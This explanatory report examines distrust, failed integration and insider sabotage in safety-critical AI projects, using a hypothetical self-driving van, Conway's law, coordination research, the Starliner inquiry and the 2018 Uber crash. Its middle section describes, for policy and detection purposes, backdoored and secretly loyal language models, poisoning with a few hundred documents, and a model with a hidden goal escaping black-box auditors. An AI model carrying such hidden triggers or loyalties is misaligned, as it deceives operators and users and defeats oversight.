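# Distrust, Failed Integration and Insider Sabotage in Safety-Critical AI Development

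## What integration and sabotage mean in an AI project

A safety-critical AI system, such as the software that steers a car, is one whose failure can kill, injure or do other severe harm. Different teams build its parts, and they often compete for money, computing power and standing. Distrust, where one team expects another to hold things back, mislead it or act against it, can stop the parts from working together. Rivalry can also give someone a reason to damage a colleague's work. Accident investigators have often documented failed cooperation, but proven sabotage of AI systems is rare. People easily confuse the two because both leave a system that does not work.

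Suppose a company is building a self-driving delivery van and has two teams working on collision detection. Team A uses cameras, and Team B uses a laser scanner on the roof. In spring the company will keep one detector and break up the losing team. Each detector is a *component*, a part that one team builds for a larger system. Each has to pass its output to another team's braking software. The point where the detector and the braking software meet, together with what each side assumes about the other, is an *interface*. Team A measures distance from the front bumper, while Team B measures it from the scanner, a metre and a half further back. Either choice is fine if the braking engineers know about it. If they assume distances are measured from the bumper when they are actually measured from the scanner, the van brakes a metre and a half too late, even though every component passes its own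 tests. *Integration* is the work of making the components, and the teams that build them, function as one system.

Everyone on these teams is also an *insider*, a person with legitimate access to the organisation's systems, premises or information. Team A's engineers can open Team B's training data because both teams use the same store of images and scans. Suppose that in March, Team B's detector starts missing cyclists.

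### Who builds what, and what they compete for

Large AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, take more stages to build than the van's detector, but the same problem recurs wherever one stage meets the next. Data teams collect and filter text. Pre-training teams run the long, expensive computation in which the model learns to predict that text. Post-training teams then use examples and feedback to train the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse some requests. Evaluators measure the result, and deployment engineers make it available to users at a speed and cost the company can accept.

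The leading companies keep their team structures secret, so some of the best available evidence comes from the credits pages of openly released models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) lists 19 groups of contributors, with separate ones for pre-training data, pre-training, post-training, infrastructure, deployment, and "Evaluation, Safety and Release". At least five of the 29 names under evaluation, safety and release also appear under post-training, so some of the people who examined the model had helped to shape it. Roles overlap more in smaller projects. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese collaboration, lists one contributor in ten of its eleven categories, and that person is the only name under post-training methodology. A project like that has few handovers that could go wrong, but also few people in a position to notice that contributor's mistakes.

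Teams compete for different things at different stages. Data teams compete for space in the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports a fixed budget of 100 billion tokens (short chunks of text) for the training stage after pre-training. For mathematics alone, the team considered 25 data sources, ran more than 80 small trials and kept five of the sources.

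Their procedure illustrates the difference between testing a component and testing integration. To test one source, they trained a model briefly on five billion tokens from it mixed with five billion from the web, then compared the result with a model trained on ten billion web tokens. If a source did well, they added it to a full 100-billion-token mixture to see how it worked alongside the others. They ran five major rounds of these integration tests, and also did some post-training on the resulting models to check that the gains survived the next team's work.

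Pre-training teams compete for fewer chances to get their work into a model. According to Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, by the researcher Nathan Lambert, pre-training happens in a few large runs a year, so an improvement that misses one has to wait for the next. Post-training improvements can go in more or less continuously. Lambert describes the decision about what goes into the model as a bottleneck at both stages, and he lists letting teams "territorially force their way" into the company's main project as one way to fail. AI Council's *How Open Frontier Labs Actually Train Their Models*, the abstract of a conference talk, notes that pre-training choices can also affect post-training and the running of the model much later, when a different team has to deal with them.

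Nearly everyone, including safety teams, competes for computing power. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured as of July 2023 to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Fortune (2024), citing unnamed sources, reported that the team never got close to that amount and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity. Evaluators and deployment engineers also want other things, mainly time before a release and a say in whether it happens.

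### Five explanations for one broken detector

Back to the van and its missing cyclists. At least five stories fit.

| | What happened | Did anyone mean to make the detector worse? | Did anyone hide anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A Team B engineer mislabels a batch of dusk scans | No | No |
| Poor coordination | The data team changes how it labels cyclists, and nobody's job includes telling Team B | No | No |
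| Knowledge hiding | Team A knows the shared labels are faulty; Team B asks, and Team A claims not to have looked | No, Team A wants to keep its lead | Yes |
| Open dissent | A Team B engineer thinks the detector unsafe, stops work on it and tells management why | No | No |
| Sabotage | A Team A engineer quietly deletes cyclists from Team B's training data | Yes | Yes |

Sabotage differs from honest error and poor coordination in that a person sets out to make a colleague's work or the shared system perform worse, and hides it. Honest error and poor coordination involve neither intent to harm nor concealment, and they differ from each other in where the fault lies. An honest error, such as a mislabelled batch, is a fault inside one component, which its own team can find. Poor coordination, such as changing a label without announcing it, creates a fault at the interface between components,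 which each team can miss even after inspecting its own work for weeks.

Knowledge hiding means deliberately withholding information that a colleague has asked for. Failing to volunteer information is usually just poor coordination. Silence becomes sabotage by omission if Team A's engineer keeps quiet so that Team B's detector will fail its trial, but an outsider could not tell this from the silence alone. Concealment does not prove sabotage either, since an engineer who makes an honest mistake might edit the log to avoid blame without ever wanting the detector to fail.

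Unlike the other behaviors, open dissent may well come from the person trying hardest to make the system safe. Managers can still mistake it for sabotage, because both delay a release, and end up investigating the people who warned them. They can tell the two apart because a dissenter objects under her own name.

### Why a broken system seldom reveals intent

Team B's training data contains too few cyclists. A badly written filter or a rival could have removed them, and the remaining data would be identical either way. With ordinary software, an investigator can read the faulty line of code and ask who wrote it. A trained model has no such line, because it learns its behaviour from patterns in a large amount of data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that poisoned examples can bias a model's outputs without leaving obvious traces in the finished system.

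Failed training runs are also normal in AI development. Interconnects advises managers to expect them and not to overreact. This is sound advice, but following it also makes it easier to hide deliberate sabotage of a rival's run.

Investigating suspects helps less than one would hope. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) organises the risk from insiders under means, motive and opportunity. Those headings are useful for its purpose of estimating how exposed a company is, but much less useful for identifying a culprit, because in a contest like the van's every member of Team A has all three and nearly all of them are innocent. The same guide leaves accidental capability failures out of its scope but asks companies to report breaches of security rules by staff "whether or not malicious intent was established". That seems right, because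 a company can count breaches but would have almost nothing to report if it waited for proof of motive.

Proof of intent, if there is any, mostly comes from outside the broken component. An access record may show who opened the data and when. Faults may coincide with one person's working hours, or someone may give a false answer to a direct question. This evidence survives only if someone kept records of it.

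### Degrading a model and subverting it

If someone did attack the detector, the attacker's goal still matters. Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, distinguish two kinds of attack. *Model sabotage* makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. *Model subversion* leaves the model working but secretly trains it to serve someone's purpose. Team B's detector may have been sabotaged if it misses cyclists everywhere, and has been subverted if it fails only when a certain sticker is in view.

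Banerjee and Aarne describe three forms of subversion, from the crudest up:

- *Systematic ideological bias*: the model slants its answers towards a political position. Evaluators can find this by asking it about politics many times over.
- *Basic backdoors*: the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a phrase or a visual marker, and then does something harmful. Ordinary testing will miss this unless the testers happen on the trigger.
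- *Sophisticated secret loyalties*: the model works towards the attacker's goals across many situations with no trigger at all, and adapts to avoid discovery.

They judge that current models can't scheme in this last way but may soon be able to. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* is less reassuring, partly because its threshold is lower. It counts a model as secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a particular actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. That actor may be an executive of the company that built the model. The paper says researchers can already train models that meet this definition and escape detection by auditors who can only question the model. It also cites a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Somebody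 could have planted that habit, or the model could have picked it up unintentionally in training, and we can't tell which from the behaviour alone.

Banerjee and Aarne consider degradation, by contrast, relatively easy to detect because it shows up in performance monitoring and benchmark scores. This is convincing for a finished model with a record of earlier scores. If someone adds random noise to the model's stored parameters, its error rate jumps, and the developers can compare it with earlier saved copies. The claim looks weaker for a component still under construction. If a detector has never worked well, there is no earlier good score to compare it with, and its builders may simply conclude that their idea was poor. Even when performance visibly drops, the drop alone doesn't show that a person caused it.

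The two kinds of attack also need different access. Outsiders can poison pre-training data by planting text on the public internet. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. Post-training data is mostly private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet it less carefully. They rate states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, and list personal grievance among insiders' possible motives.

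Rivalry between teams is mainly a motive for degradation. A Team A engineer who wants Team B's detector dropped gains if it performs badly in the trial. A hidden trigger would not help him, because a subverted detector could still win. Subversion suits someone who wants the model to succeed and be widely used, such as a foreign intelligence service or an ambitious executive.

Banerjee and Aarne's scheme leaves out bugs planted in the systems that train models, though they call such attacks "quite plausible". This omission matters when studying how colleagues undermine one another, because the best-known accusation from inside an AI company, ByteDance's against an intern, concerns interference with training. Here *sabotage* means any deliberate, usually hidden action to make a colleague's work or a shared system, including one used for training, perform worse.

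### What the evidence can show

Accident reports are the strongest evidence about integration. Investigators can obtain records, interview staff and reconstruct what each component did second by second, as they did after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. However, they look for causes and seldom have reason to ask whether anyone wanted a colleague to fail. They also investigate only after an accident, so they cannot tell how many equally divided projects did no harm.

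Court filings deal with intent directly, since a company that accuses an employee has to say what he did and why it thinks he did it on purpose. But a complaint is one party's account, and if the case settles, a court may never test it. Filings may also stay scarce. Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether the main American computer-crime statute covers employees who subvert a model using their legitimate access.

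Experiments are useful because the researcher knows the truth. Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, describes one in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and set teams of auditors to find it. The auditors with access to the model's internal parameters and training data found the goal, but the team that could only query the model did not. This is good evidence about detection, but not about how often anyone plants such a goal in a real company. Experiments on rivalry have a similar limit, because volunteers playing for small prizes have less to lose than engineers whose team may disappear.

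Accounts from anonymous staff are sometimes the only evidence available, and they count for more when several people describe the same thing, as Fortune's sources did about the missing computing power. Even so, people who talk to reporters about a budget fight often have a side in it. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* repeats a rumour that internal politics brought down the organisation behind Llama, Meta's family of models, and a story that laboratories have had to pay off top researchers who complained that their ideas were not in the final model. Lambert says he does not know whether the second is exactly true. Such stories can help investigators work out what to look for, but they are poor proof that it happened. Lambert also had the impression that Chinese laboratories were on good terms with each other, but a reader claiming to work at one of them replied that the tribalism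 was real and that people may not have wanted to show it to a visitor.

Unlike most crashes, sabotage can also go unreported. Banerjee notes that victims are reluctant to admit that someone compromised their systems, and that nobody hears about the most successful operations. Police file a report when a van hits a cyclist on a public road, but a detector that loses an internal contest probably gets only a line in a planning document, whether or not sabotage was the reason.

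## Why parts built by separate teams fail to work together

A component can fail when combined with others even if nobody wants it to. In the delivery van example, one informal question about where Team B measured distance from would have prevented the late braking. Colleagues who get along often make mistakes like this, but distrust makes them more likely and harder to repair.

### Systems that copy their organisation charts

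The usual starting point is *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), an article by the computer programmer Melvin Conway. Conway argued that organisations design systems whose structure copies their own lines of communication, a claim now known as Conway's law.

Conway's argument compares two diagrams. In the first, each dot is a component of the system, and a line joins any two components that have an interface. In the second, each dot is a design group, and a line joins any two groups that talk to each other. If two components exchange anything, the groups that designed them must have agreed how, so a line in the first diagram implies a line in the second. If two components have no interface, their designers had nothing to negotiate. In the full text, which Softpanorama's *Conway law* reprints with notes, Conway calls this relation a homomorphism, meaning a mapping that preserves structure.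 The two diagrams are identical when each group builds exactly one component. If a group builds several, a single dot in the second diagram represents them all.

Conway gives the example of a research firm that had eight people to write two compilers, programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions. The firm put five people on COBOL and three on ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ended up running in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

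Managers therefore rule out some designs just by choosing the teams. If the van's camera and scanner engineers never talk, nobody will build a detector that combines both kinds of reading at an early stage, however good it might be.

Conway thought large projects suffer most. A manager who misses a deadline without having used all his staff looks negligent, so he adds people. The number of pairs of people who might need to talk grows roughly with the square of the headcount, from 45 pairs among ten people to 4,950 among a hundred. Managers then have to restrict who talks to whom so that anyone can get work done, and the system ends up with gaps between parts whose builders didn't talk to each other.

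Conway put the word "proof" in quotation marks, and he later recalled that the *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the article because he had not proved his thesis. The argument is weak where it says that two groups "must" agree on an interface. They must agree if their components are to work together, but nothing forces them to. Softpanorama's notes mention the Mars Climate Orbiter, a NASA spacecraft lost because one team worked in American customary units and another in metric. The components exchanged numbers, but their builders had not agreed on the units. Conway's law therefore fits systems whose parts work together, and failures happen where components connect but their teams have not agreed on the interface.

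### Counting the missing conversations

Researchers can measure that disagreement. Marcelo Cataldo and colleagues developed a score called *socio-technical congruence*, which compares the coordination that a piece of work requires with the coordination that took place. They start with two tables. The first, *A*, records which engineer works on which part of the system. The second, *D*, records which parts depend on each other, for instance because engineers usually have to change them together. Multiplying them as *A* × *D* × *A*ᵀ, where *A*ᵀ is the first table turned on its side, gives a third table showing which pairs of engineers need to coordinate. The score is then a simple fraction:

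congruence = (required pairs who did coordinate) ÷ (all required pairs)

Suppose four engineers on the van each work on one thing: the camera detector, the scanner detector, the braking software or the shared labels. Both detectors depend on the labels, and the braking software depends on both detectors, so four pairs of engineers need to talk. If the scanner engineer never speaks to the labels engineer, only three of those pairs talk, and congruence is 0.75. Extra conversations between the two detector engineers don't raise it, because neither detector depends on the other. The scanner engineer would not notice a change in how the company labels cyclists.

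Cataldo's group identified who actually coordinated from traces such as comments on a change request, online chat, and whether two people shared a team or a site. Their first study covered 114 developers in eight teams at three sites. According to the summary of that early work in *Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence*, teams with high congruence resolved defects faster. *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, by Cataldo and James Herbsleb, extended the test to two large projects at two companies with different products and levels of process maturity. Gaps between required and actual coordination significantly increased software failures.

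Herbsleb and Mockus's *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* found that changes split across sites took about two and a half times as long as similar changes made at a single site. The figure measures only delay, and some of that delay may come from problems of distance other than missed conversations.

All of these studies are observational, so the researchers could not control which engineers talked to each other. A tangled piece of code may cause both missed conversations and bugs, and statistical controls only partly deal with this. *Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence* also points out that the score, in its original form, counts every link equally. This matters for safety because a missing conversation about the brakes lowers the score no more than one about the colour of a menu. *The Role of Domain Knowledge and Cross-Functional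 Communication in Socio-Technical Coordination* adds that most of this research follows developers through code and bug records, and overlooks testers, analysts and project managers. In an AI project, the same approach would leave out many of the people who label data or evaluate the model.

The standard engineering remedy is to divide the system so cleanly that teams seldom need to talk. This helps, but Cataldo and Herbsleb object that the theory behind it treats dependencies as fixed, when they keep changing during the work. The van's teams may have needed no contact with the data team in January and a lot in March. Conway had already observed that the first design is almost never the best one, and that an organisation therefore has to be able to change its lines of communication when the design changes.

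### Specialists need more integrating

Better communication channels will not help much if the people using them mean different things by the same words. Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch of Harvard Business School studied this problem in *Differentiation and Integration in Complex Organizations* (1967), which compared six plastics companies. Their book of the same year, *Organization and Environment*, added packaged food and container companies, for ten in all.

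They defined *differentiation* as the differences in how people in separate departments think and work, not just the existence of separate departments. They used questionnaires and interviews to compare sales, production and research units on four things: how formal the unit's structure was, how far ahead its members looked, what goals they cared about, and whether they dealt with colleagues mainly through the task or through personal relations. A research chemist might wait years to learn whether an idea was any good, while a production manager found out the same day. To measure *integration*, they asked managers how well each pair of departments worked together.

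Within the companies, pairs of departments that differed more tended to work together less well, but the most successful plastics companies had departments that differed a great deal and still cooperated well. Because the science and the market both changed quickly, these companies needed chemists who thought like chemists, and they put extra effort into coordinating them with other departments. They had whole departments for this job, staffed by people who understood both sides and whom colleagues respected for their knowledge. Their managers also tended to discuss disagreements openly and work through them, rather than smooth them over or let the more powerful side impose an answer. In the container business, where little changed, the more successful company had units that differed less and coordinated them in simpler ways.

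The study compared ten companies at a single point in time, so it can't show that integrating effort caused the success. Profitable companies can more easily afford a department for integration. Other researchers also questioned the study's measures of uncertainty in each company's surroundings. Still, the mechanism is believable, and teams within AI companies are highly differentiated. Pre-training and post-training teams, for instance, work to such different schedules that they will have different ideas of what "nearly ready" means. Both ideas are reasonable, so someone has to explain to each team what the other means.

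### What distrust adds

So far everyone has been willing to talk. But Team A and Team B are competing to survive, so suppose each now expects the other to withhold information.

Psychologists have found that groups can easily be turned against each other. In experiments published in 1971, Henri Tajfel and colleagues sorted schoolboys on trivial grounds, such as a supposed taste for one painter over another, and had them hand out small sums of money. The boys favoured their own group, and often gave up some of its money to widen its lead over the other. At an Oklahoma summer camp in 1954, Muzafer Sherif and his team had two groups of eleven-year-olds compete for prizes. The boys traded insults and raided each other's cabins, but got on better after the researchers gave them problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a failed water supply. Unlike Tajfel's experiments, Sherif's staged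 field study had no comparison group, and an earlier attempt had failed to produce the hostility he wanted. The boys in these studies had no careers at stake and no safety-critical system to build, so the results tell us more about why rivalry starts easily than about how it affects engineering.

In a project like the van's, the damage probably starts when engineers don't ask the other team questions. A Team B engineer finds odd labels among the dusk scans, but asking Team A about them would reveal that her detector is performing poorly, and she doubts she would get a straight answer. Amy Edmondson's 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company found that people asked for help and discussed mistakes more in teams where they felt safe doing so. This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since people who ask awkward questions without suffering for it learn that asking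 is safe.

*Knowledge Hiding in Organizations* (Connelly et al., 2012) describes three ways people withhold information that a colleague asks for. Someone *playing dumb* pretends not to know. *Evasive hiding* means giving a misleading answer, or promising a full one later and never delivering it. *Rationalised hiding* means giving a reason for not sharing, such as confidentiality, which may be true. Distrust of the person asking predicted all three, but the results are correlational and rely on employees' own reports. Later meta-analyses mostly pool similar surveys, which gives a more precise estimate of how closely distrust and hiding are related but can't establish which comes first.

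In a 1972 experiment, Dale Zand gave groups of managers the same business problem and led half the groups to expect trustworthy colleagues and half to expect untrustworthy ones. The low-trust groups shared less accurate information, were less clear about their goals and considered fewer solutions. Zand had created the distrust beforehand, so it came before these problems. Matej Černe and colleagues (2014) combined a survey of 240 employees with an experiment on 132 students and described a loop in which people who hid knowledge had knowledge hidden from them in return, and their own creative work suffered, particularly where the setting encouraged them to outdo one another.

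Distrust also makes people redo work that already exists. Engineers call the rejection of outside ideas "not invented here". Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen (1982) studied 50 research and development groups and found that performance had dropped noticeably, along with communication with outsiders, in groups whose members had been together for about five years. They were not studying rivalry, but Tanya Menon, Leigh Thompson and Hoon-Seok Choi (2006) were, partly through experiments. They found that people were readier to use a good idea from a competing company than one from a rival colleague, because following a colleague seemed to lower their status. If that holds for engineers, Team B would more readily copy a labelling scheme from a competitor's published paper than from Team A.

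Suppose Team B relabels the dusk scans itself. This wastes a week, but the inconsistent labels are a bigger problem. Team A labels a person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist, while Team B labels the same person as a pedestrian, so the braking software receives labels whose meaning depends on which team applied them. The studies above don't measure how often distrust leads to this kind of duplication, and the link is an inference from the evidence on rejected ideas.

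People are also slow to pass on bad news. William Read (1962) compared 52 pairs of managers and their superiors at three companies. The managers who most wanted promotion gave their superiors the least accurate picture of their problems, especially when they distrusted them. His evidence is correlational. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser (1970) found in experiments that people were slower to pass on bad news than good news even to a stranger. Some delay is therefore normal even when people have nothing to fear, and competition adds a reason to fear sharing bad news.

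Eventually the two teams disagree about whether the scanner can detect cyclists at dusk. If neither accepts the other's test results, more tests will not settle the question, and it goes to someone senior, who probably understands the detectors less well than either team. The losing team may also learn to lobby the boss in the next dispute. The better companies in Lawrence and Lorsch's study usually avoided imposing answers from above.

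Each of these studies tests one link in the chain, mostly in a different kind of workplace, and the whole chain is still a conjecture. Accident investigators can sometimes find several links in one project.

### Starliner's thrusters

On 5 June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule launched with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, towards the International Space Station. About a day later, as it approached the station, five of its manoeuvring thrusters failed. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), the capsule could no longer move forward, and the crew had only weak control over its pitch and yaw. Flight controllers got four of the thrusters working again and the capsule docked. NASA and Boeing engineers then spent the summer arguing about whether the capsule could safely bring the astronauts home. It flew back empty in September. Wilmore and Williams returned in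 March 2025 in a capsule built by SpaceX, Boeing's competitor.

NASA's Starliner inquiry didn't concern an AI system, but few inquiries have looked so closely at how engineers from two organisations treated each other. NASA appointed an independent team in February 2025 to examine technical, organisational and cultural causes, and released the team's 311-page report on 19 February 2026 (NASA, 2026). The Space Review notes that NASA blacked out many details of the leaks and thruster failures but much less of the section on the organisation. Outsiders can therefore check more of what the report says about the quarrels than about the technical failures.

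The capsule's components worked on their own but failed together. An unsigned New Space Economy summary of the report describes three sources of heat around the thrusters: the sun, the thrusters' own repeated firing, and larger engines mounted next to them. Together these vaporised some of the oxidiser, the liquid that lets the fuel burn. Heat also pushed a swollen Teflon seal into the path of the flow. Less oxidiser reached the combustion chamber, the pressure dropped, and the capsule's fault-detection software shut the thrusters off, as designed.

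Ground tests had missed the heat that built up in flight because engineers ran the thrusters apart from the rest of the vehicle and cooled them between runs to save time. The integration tests used in developing Olmo 3 guarded against the same kind of problem, where parts that work separately fail together.

Other faults came to light as well. The table follows New Space Economy's summary.

| Fault | Physical explanation | What is known about how it got through |
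|---|---|---|
| Five service-module thrusters shut off | Vaporised oxidiser and a deformed Teflon seal | Testers did not reproduce the heat of a whole vehicle in flight |
| One crew-module thruster failed during the return | Probably corrosion by an acid that formed from leftover propellant | Still under investigation |
| Seven of eight helium manifolds leaked | Oxidiser vapour degraded the seals, and some O-rings were the wrong size | The seal material was unsuited to the oxidiser |
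| The engines for leaving orbit could not tolerate two separate failures | A design flaw from early development | Reviewers checked complex diagrams by hand and overlooked it until shortly before launch |

Starliner had shown problems on earlier flights. On its first uncrewed flight, in 2019, the capsule set its clock wrongly after reading the time from its rocket about 11 hours before launch. This was a clear interface fault, and one of two software errors that NASA and Boeing investigated afterwards. Thrusters failed on that flight and again on the second uncrewed flight in 2022. The capsule's computers could command bursts as short as five thousandths of a second but recorded the pressure much less often, so many short bursts never appeared in the data. According to New Space Economy, engineers blamed the early failures on faulty sensors. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said the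 investigations had often stopped before reaching the direct cause or had accepted the fault as unexplained.

### Too few questions before launch, too little trust after it

The investigators named three root causes, according to The Space Review. NASA took a hands-off approach at the start of the programme and never learned enough about the spacecraft. Boeing's systems engineering and integration were inadequate during design, so the thrusters operated outside the conditions for which Boeing had qualified them. The programme also accepted more risk because it wanted two successful suppliers. "Root cause" here means the decisions that let a poorly understood spacecraft fly. NASA says technical work on the thrusters continues, so the physical explanation isn't fully settled.

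Distrust isn't on that list, and if anything, NASA began by trusting Boeing too much. In June 2026, NASA's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General, concluded in *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* that the agency had been overconfident because Boeing had long experience and was using components that had already flown. The audit links that overconfidence to NASA's acceptance of unrealistic schedules.

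NASA was buying rides in a vehicle that Boeing owned, and this arrangement also discouraged questions. According to a passage of the report that Zimmerman quotes in *NASA on Starliner*, agreements and guidance "prohibited" NASA teams from giving feedback during key design phases, or from insisting that Boeing resolve the feedback they did give. Conway would have recognised the problem, since the people who built the thrusters needed to talk to the people who would have to judge them safe, and the contract prevented this.

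Robert Zimmerman, a space writer who wants less government control, draws the opposite lesson from the same passage. He blames Boeing, because SpaceX had similar freedom and built a capsule that works. He has a point, since SpaceX won its certification in 2020 and had flown 12 crewed missions by the time of the audit. But one success and one failure can't show that the hands-off approach did no harm. Boeing may have needed an inquisitive customer in a way that a company with strong internal integration does not.

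Some NASA officials were reluctant to challenge Boeing's interpretations for a different reason. The agency wanted two companies able to reach the station, and these officials worried that Boeing might leave the programme, according to the report, as covered by Reuters (Roulette, 2026). Depending on a partner may discourage questions as much as distrusting one does. The schedule also made it awkward to raise doubts. For 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight, the official launch date was no more than six months away, The Space Review reports, so there was seldom a convenient time to start a long investigation.

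Open distrust mostly shows up after the docking, when NASA and Boeing had to decide together how to bring the astronauts home. The investigators interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers. Several described some of the same steps that the research on distrust would predict:

- People complained about access to data. Scientific American reports concerns over openness, and says staff outside Boeing and NASA's Commercial Crew Program felt particularly excluded. New Space Economy mentions a suspicion that others were sharing data selectively.
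- Engineers spent time guarding against being left out. The mission management meetings had no published agenda, so people went to all of them for fear of missing the one that decided the crew's return. Technical teams meanwhile said they had too little time to study the data.
- Objecting became unpleasant. Interviewees recalled shouting, and Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* mentions people berating safety engineers while their microphones were muted. Some thought optimistic managers at NASA and Boeing were lobbying for the capsule when they presented data.
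- Nobody knew how to end an argument. One official told the investigators that there was no clear path for resolving conflict between the teams, which is a gap that a *technical authority*, someone outside the project's chain of command who can block an unsafe decision, might have filled.

Some of the complaints about data may not describe knowledge hiding. Refusing a request from NASA would be knowledge hiding, but if Boeing engineers failed to invite someone to a meeting, the reason may have been poor coordination or a manager's attempt to keep a crowded meeting small. Interviews can establish that people felt shut out more easily than they can establish why. The people giving these accounts were also looking back on a bitter dispute, and the investigators had no calm, otherwise identical mission for comparison. The published accounts contain no allegation that anyone tampered with the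 spacecraft or wanted it to fail.

NASA already knew too little about the vehicle when the thrusters overheated, so the failure did not result from distrust, but the two sides then lacked the shared knowledge to settle their argument about it. New Space Economy's summary supports this account, attributing slower decisions and increased mistrust to limited knowledge of the propulsion system. After mistrust grew, people doubted even the data they had. Some felt that NASA was having to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe.

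Friendlier teams might have decided sooner, but they might also have accepted Boeing's optimism. When the spacecraft returned without a crew, a thruster on the crew module failed, leaving a single working backup for one direction of control. The investigators wrote that losing the backup would have meant losing a crew. The people who had argued against putting Wilmore and Williams on board were right to worry, even though nobody had predicted that particular fault. Their disagreement was useful, and the meetings were bad because such people suffered for speaking up.

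Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's outside safety panel, said that promptly declaring a mishap after the docking would have greatly improved communication about who had the authority to decide on the crew's return. According to NASA's Office of Inspector General, ambiguous reporting rules helped delay the mishap classification for 21 months.

### Repairing the hardware and the relationship

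The report contains 61 formal recommendations, according to Michigan Public's *NASA chief blasts Boeing, space agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026). New Space Economy describes proposals to test the propulsion system in its complete flight arrangement with realistic heat, redesign the helium seals, and record pressures more often. The investigators also want clear lines of authority, more openness about data, and work to rebuild trust between the engineering teams. Isaacman promised that no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the technical causes and fully qualified the propulsion system. Boeing said it had made substantial progress on the technical faults and had changed its culture.

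The first group will be easier to check, because engineers can heat a thruster until it fails, change the seal and heat it again. When a company announces a new culture, outsiders can't tell whether junior engineers now dare to contradict their managers. A contract can require better access to data, but the customer may not use it. NASA already had a limited contractual right to see the training data from Boeing's flight simulator, but NASA OIG found that the agency never used it, and so never fully analysed the failures that had occurred in simulation.

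## The 2018 Uber crash: two braking systems and divided teams

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Business Insider, she was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving vehicle. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), had fitted with sensors and software. The car came with a Volvo automatic emergency brake that could detect pedestrians, and Uber's software could brake too. Neither braked hard for Herzberg. Volvo's system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, and Uber's engineers had restricted how soon and how hard their software could brake in an emergency.

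Federal investigators documented the two braking systems in detail. The accounts of rivalry inside ATG come mostly from unnamed employees who talked to a journalist, and they overlap with the investigators' findings less than one might expect.

### The last six seconds

The main record of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. NTSB staff reconstructed the crash from data the car had recorded.

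Uber's software first used radar, cameras and lidar (a laser scanner) to classify each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted where the object would go, using its past positions and a goal that depended on its class. For example, the goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was usually to continue along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

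Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions and started again. A single position gives no direction, although two positions half a second apart are enough to show that someone is crossing a road. Because Herzberg's classification kept changing, the software repeatedly lost the earlier positions it needed to tell that she was crossing.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
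|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle, then alternating with other | Alternately standing still and moving along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
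| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer; one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed a little only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

The prediction step needed a stable classification, which the classification step did not supply. This was a fault in the interface between the two steps, although the NTSB does not say whether different teams wrote them.

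The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's analysis, it could still identify them, and might have predicted that a pedestrian would cross if it had tracked that person continuously. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* instead reported that the software could not classify anything as a pedestrian except near a crosswalk.

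ATG's trainers taught new operators to look out for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road. The trainers were therefore preparing operators for a hazard that the developers had left out of the software. The developers may have known about the hazard and relied on the operators, or they may never have heard about the operators' experience.

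### One second without braking

With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency, which ATG defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking force that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. By design, the software then waited one second before braking, a delay ATG called *action suppression*. This gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and look for another path. It also gave the operator time to take over, though no alarm alerted her.

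After that second, the software could brake up to its limit if doing so would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, even when braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

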